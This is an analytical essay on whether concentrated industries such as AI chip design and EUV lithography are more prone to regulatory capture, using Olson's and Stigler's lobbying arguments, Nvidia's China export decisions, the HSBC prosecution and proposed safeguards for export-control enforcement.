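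Suppose a rule costs an industry $5.5 billion, the amount Nvidia first expected to lose when the United States restricted its H20 chip. A sole supplier would bear all of it, while each of 10,000 equal firms would bear $550,000. Suppose also that a $10 million lobbying campaign raises the chance of repeal by five percentage points. The campaign is worth $275 million to a sole supplier, which would therefore pay for it, but only $27,500 to each of the 10,000 firms. The firms could split the cost at $1,000 each, but if each contribution has a ten-thousandth of the campaign's effect, it is worth only $2.75 to the firm that makes it.

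In general, a firm will pay for the whole campaign by itself if

$$p \times s_i \times L > c$$

Here $L$ is the rule's cost to the industry, $s_i$ is the firm's share of that cost, $p$ is the increase in the chance of repeal, and $c$ is the cost of the campaign. With these numbers, any firm that bears more than 3.6 percent of the rule's cost would pay for the campaign.

The HHI roughly measures how much each firm has at stake. If costs are proportional to market share, the average dollar of cost falls on a firm with a share of $\sum_i s_i^2$, which is the HHI divided by 10,000. That share is 0.01 percent for 10,000 equal banks, about 14 percent for cloud companies, about 75 percent for AI chip designers, and 100 percent for makers of EUV machines.

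Olson adds that the member with the most at stake tends to bear the burden for everyone else. AMD may have benefited this way in 2025. After Nvidia's chief executive met the president, AMD got the same terms as Nvidia for selling AI chips to China.

### How dispersed industries organise

Real banks are far from equal, and the largest have enough at stake to pay for lobbying that also benefits the rest. The ten institutions that file the most suspicious activity reports each file an average of 4.8 percent of the total. A bank that bore 4.8 percent of the $5.5 billion would gain about $13 million from the campaign, which is more than the campaign's full $10 million cost.

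Smaller firms can organise through trade associations. Olson explains that large groups survive by offering *selective incentives*, benefits that only contributors receive. Doctors join professional associations partly for journals and insurance, and American farm organisations collect dues from the rebates that cooperatives pay their members. A banking association can similarly sell training and legal advice and spend part of its income on lobbying.

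Dispersed industries also have more voters. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors, and give political parties votes and resources in return. In one of his examples, the oil import quotas that the United States set in 1959 favored small firms. The smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent.

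Stigler had little evidence that concentration itself helps an industry capture its regulator. He suggested that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into lobbying, but only as a plausible conjecture. He also examined when US states began to license 11 occupations. Across all of them, states tended to license earlier where more of an occupation's members worked in large cities, while the occupation's size made no clear difference. This fits the idea that groups which can organise easily get more from government, but it measures how close together people work, not how few firms employ them. According to a reassessment on ProMarket, the blog of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, his article made major contributions but he overclaimed.

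Increases in concentration therefore probably matter most when concentration is low. An industry of 10,000 equal firms may have no firm willing to pay for lobbying, whereas an industry with a few large firms already has at least one. Further concentration mainly affects how much the largest firm is willing to spend. In the example, a sole supplier could spend up to $275 million and still expect to gain.

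### Market power and political power

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) argues that a firm with market power is more able to influence government, because it has high profits to spend, and has more need to, because it fears that a government will take those profits away. He warns of a "Medici vicious circle", in which a firm uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money.

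His most striking example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly on British trade with Asia in 1600. The company bought out a rival, lent the Treasury £3.2 million, lobbied and paid bribes. It kept the last part of the monopoly until 1833.

A powerful firm can also have influence without spending anything. An official may hope to work for it one day, and Zingales notes that such hopes are stronger when the firm seems certain to last. During the 2008 financial crisis, a job at JP Morgan Chase was a more credible prospect than one at Citigroup, which looked as if it might fail. By this reasoning, Nvidia's strong position could influence officials who have never received a job offer from the company.

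Zingales makes a persuasive case that the circle can happen, but his examples don't show how often it does. He says the circle depends on conditions outside the market, including campaign-finance laws, the press, and the independence of prosecutors and judges. Two equally concentrated industries could therefore have very different political power.

### Four dangers of relying on a few firms

A government that gives enforcement duties to a few powerful firms faces four dangers:

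1. A firm may influence the people who write or apply the rules.
2. A firm may become too important to punish.
3. A firm may use its duties against rivals or customers.
4. The government of the firm's home country may use the firm for its own ends.

Companies can influence rule-makers through knowledge as well as money. When one company designs most of the chips, officials may hear only its answer to a technical question, such as whether a chip can report its location. If there were many designers, a competitor might contradict a misleading answer.

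A duty to refuse suspicious customers can also give a firm a pretext for refusing a rival. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that companies acting as enforcers could exercise authority without accountability, since courts are unlikely to overturn their decisions and the public has little say in them. A cloud company could use the duty against customers it competes with, and a chip designer could be stricter with customers in which it hasn't invested.

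Stigler describes an earlier use of safety rules against competitors. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Damage to roads can't explain the difference, because a truck with a given load does the same damage however many stations it serves.

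The home government's interests may differ from those of every other country that relies on the firm. The Netherlands has defended ASML's sales to China against American pressure, while the United States has taken a share of the revenue from Nvidia's sales there. A customer that distrusts one bank's government can often find a bank elsewhere, but buyers of EUV machines have no alternative to ASML. They also can't count on competition law to create one. Akimitsu points out that a country's antitrust authorities have no power over the most concentrated layers when those layers are abroad or state-controlled. Nvidia is an exception for the United States, because US courts could in principle break it up.

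### HSBC and the firm too important to punish

A firm can become too important to punish even in an industry with thousands of competitors. In 2012, the British bank HSBC reached a $1.92 billion settlement with US authorities for violating anti-money-laundering law (Dodd Frank Update, *Was HSBC 'too big to jail'?*, 2016). Mexican and Colombian drug cartels had laundered money through the bank. The Justice Department agreed not to pursue criminal charges as long as HSBC kept to the settlement.

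Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee investigated that decision and found, in *Too Big to Jail* (2016), that prosecutors had recommended charges and that Attorney General Eric Holder had overruled them. Naylor (2016), in *House Report Shows Attorney General Holder Overruled His Lead Prosecutor*, says Holder was concerned that a prosecution would seriously harm the financial system.

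Black (2016), in *US Justice Department blocked prosecution of HSBC bank*, reports that Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had sent the US administration a warning. HSBC's home government was therefore helping to make the bank harder to punish, much as the Dutch government now protects ASML's business.

The findings need some caution because the staff belonged to the party opposed to the administration they were investigating, they published in an election year, and the committee did not formally adopt their report. They also complained that the Justice Department had withheld information despite a subpoena. The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016) uses the findings to dispute Holder's claim that prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge big banks. But Holder was talking about the financial crisis that began in 2007,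 and the HSBC case was about money laundering. He could have been right about the evidence from the crisis and still have been too lenient with HSBC.

If the staff's account is correct, HSBC escaped prosecution because of its size and its connections to other banks. A bank can be large and closely connected to others even when it has many competitors, so a low HHI does not prevent this kind of escape. The account does not prove capture, since Holder may honestly have believed that a prosecution would do the public more harm than good.

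The BNP Paribas case two years later suggests that prosecutors have other options. That bank was also very large, and closing it was not a credible threat, but a limited penalty was. It pleaded guilty and survived, and New York suspended only part of its dollar clearing.

Limited penalties would be even more useful in the compute supply chain, where the public has fewer substitutes. Stopping all of Nvidia's sales for a month, at its summer 2026 revenue, would delay more than $30 billion worth of products, mostly for customers who had done nothing wrong. BIS could instead suspend exports of one product or to one region, or restrict the managers responsible.

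### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that critics see capture wherever a regulated company benefits. They require evidence of three things:

1. A definition of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

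Neither a motive nor a document showing what a company hoped for is enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who later became attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek to abolish the industry's new regulator, arguing that such commissions tend to adopt "the business and railroad view of things" as they age. The letter records only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

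Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under *weak capture*, the industry makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or completely replaced it. They call it *corrosive capture* when companies weaken rules that burden them. This is the kind to look for in export controls, since Nvidia wants fewer restrictions, not protection from new competitors.

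The test may be too strict for practical use. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted new airlines for decades, the closest American example, but they find the proof incomplete even there. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor, would instead presume capture when an agency consistently adopts what regulated companies propose, according to an account of a panel discussion in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016). His approach would catch more real cases, but it would also count an agency as captured if it followed an industry's advice because the advice was good.

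### Testing the Nvidia episode

The public interest in chip exports is hard to define. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests looking at what legislators wrote into law. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told officials to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security. But it also told them to consider the effect on the US economy and to preserve American leadership in technology. Nvidia appeals to the same law as its critics when it argues that sales to China keep developers dependent on American chips.

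Four decisions favoured Nvidia, at least for a time. For each one, the table shows what the company reportedly did and what an investigator would still need to know.

| Decision | Nvidia's action | Other possible causes | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing H20 sales again | Its chief executive met the president | Trade talks with China; the 15 percent payment | Officials' security assessments before and after the meeting |
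| Allowing H200 sales | Its chief executive lobbied for access | The 25 percent payment; a belief that sales would hold back Huawei | The advice each department gave |
| Setting the checks on H200 buyers | Its general counsel called one draft term a deal-killer | Ordinary bargaining over what was practical | The terms of the licences, compared with the draft |
| Delaying Megaspeed's listing | Its general counsel contacted the head of BIS and the investigators | The prosecutors' request to pause; the trade agreement | The reasons for that request, and any committee votes |

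The H200 decision comes closest to meeting the test. Officials allowed sales of a much more powerful chip than before, and Nvidia openly sought the change. But an investigator would have to show that the sales harmed the public interest as Congress defined it, and that the president would probably have decided otherwise without the lobbying. The Megaspeed delay is easier to criticise as policy, since nobody has given a convincing public reason for it, but there is less evidence that Nvidia caused it.

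Comparing Nvidia with other companies would help in both cases. People familiar with the matter have said that BIS staff needed special permission to send requests about Nvidia but not about AMD or Super Micro. If so, a criminal investigation would not easily explain the difference. Investigators could also compare how long BIS took to act on similar suspicions about customers of less influential suppliers.

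The definition also requires that policy shift "consistently or repeatedly" toward the industry. Policy on Nvidia has moved in both directions, most recently toward tighter rules in November 2026. The public evidence makes weak corrosive capture plausible but does not prove it. Strong capture is unlikely, because the controls still limit China's access to Nvidia's best chips, and abolishing them would not serve the purpose Congress set.

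### The case for having few firms to watch

Concentration also makes it easier to supervise the regulated firms. An agency with 200 inspectors who each work 250 days a year can spend five inspector-days a year on each of 10,000 firms, but if there are only five firms, it can assign 40 full-time inspectors to each. *The New Gatekeepers* similarly argues that large companies that enforce rules on others are easier to supervise than a whole new category of firms, because agencies already regulate these companies directly.

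Large firms' failures are also easier to notice. Many American banks neglected their cash reports for about fifteen years before the Bank of Boston case, whereas TSMC's mistake led to new rules within months of its discovery.

Public attention also reduces the advantage of a small group, which does best on narrow questions that nobody else follows. Sales of AI chips to China now interest several congressional committees, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the press. Nvidia's critics are organised too. But attention comes and goes, and companies negotiate many details of the rules in private.

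An agency could also station staff inside a firm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and limits how long they can stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Bank supervisors had examiners inside the largest American banks before the 2008 crisis but failed to stop much of the risk-taking that led to it. Carpenter and Moss describe how constant contact can lead regulators to think like the people they regulate, without any bribe or threat. Resident staff therefore need to rotate and report to someone outside the firm.

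Inspectors also need access to the right records. An inspector at Nvidia's headquarters would see its direct sales but could miss chips that customers bought through its partners. Even with few firms to oversee, a regulator may have far fewer resources than they do. The $450 million that the Trump administration requested to fund BIS for a year is about what Nvidia takes in every ten hours.

Concentration makes close supervision affordable because the government has few firms to watch, but it also gives each firm more reason and more money to resist. Without close supervision, a concentrated industry is therefore probably easier to capture than a dispersed one.

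### Safeguards

One safeguard is to separate the officials who license exports from those who promote them. The Commerce Department does both, and the government also collects a share of H200 sales. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had a similar conflict because it collected royalties from oil companies while regulating their safety. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, when critics called the agency a rubber stamp for BP, the government divided its work among three new bodies. It also tightened safety rules, so it is hard to tell how much the separation achieved. Moving BIS out of Commerce would remove one conflict, but its head would still answer to the same president.

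Giving several agencies a vote makes it harder for a company to win by influencing one of them. If each of five agencies has a 20 percent chance of being too lenient, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority is too lenient is about 6 percent. The protection largely disappears if the president instructs all five or if the chair can keep a case from coming to a vote, as Commerce may have done with Megaspeed. A deadline after which any member could force a vote would limit the chair's power to block cases without letting any single agency list a company on its own.

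Public data would help outsiders notice a change in policy. The Entity List is public, which is the only reason Senator Warren could point out that BIS had stopped adding names to it. Licences are mostly confidential, so nobody outside the government can count approvals in the same way. BIS could publish the number and total computing power of the chips it approves for each country, perhaps after a six-month delay to protect commercial secrets. The figures would show whether approvals rose after a company's lobbying, though not why officials approved a sale.

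Outside auditors are much less useful if the company chooses and pays them. Facebook was already under its auditing order when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of its users. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a better arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. BIS could assign auditors to chip sellers and charge the sellers a fee. But there are so few large sellers that an auditor might still hope to work for one of them later.

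Rewards for whistleblowers work best when a company is hiding something. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases that their information makes possible, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since the programme began. On the same terms, the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials would have earned an informant $25 million to $76 million. An employee who knew about replica servers would have had a strong reason to report them. But rewards that depend on a penalty are of little use if officials already know about a violation and choose not to act.

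Imposing duties at more than one layer of the supply chain limits the damage if a company captures the officials who regulate it. If Nvidia persuaded BIS to relax its checks on buyers, reports from server makers and data centres could still reveal where the chips went. This safeguard is strongest when different agencies, preferably in different countries, receive the reports. TSMC, Nvidia and the server makers all earn more when Nvidia sells more chips, so they may well lobby for the same exemptions, which would weaken the safeguard. Banks and insurers that deal with the buyers have much less to gain from those sales, so their records are a useful independent check.
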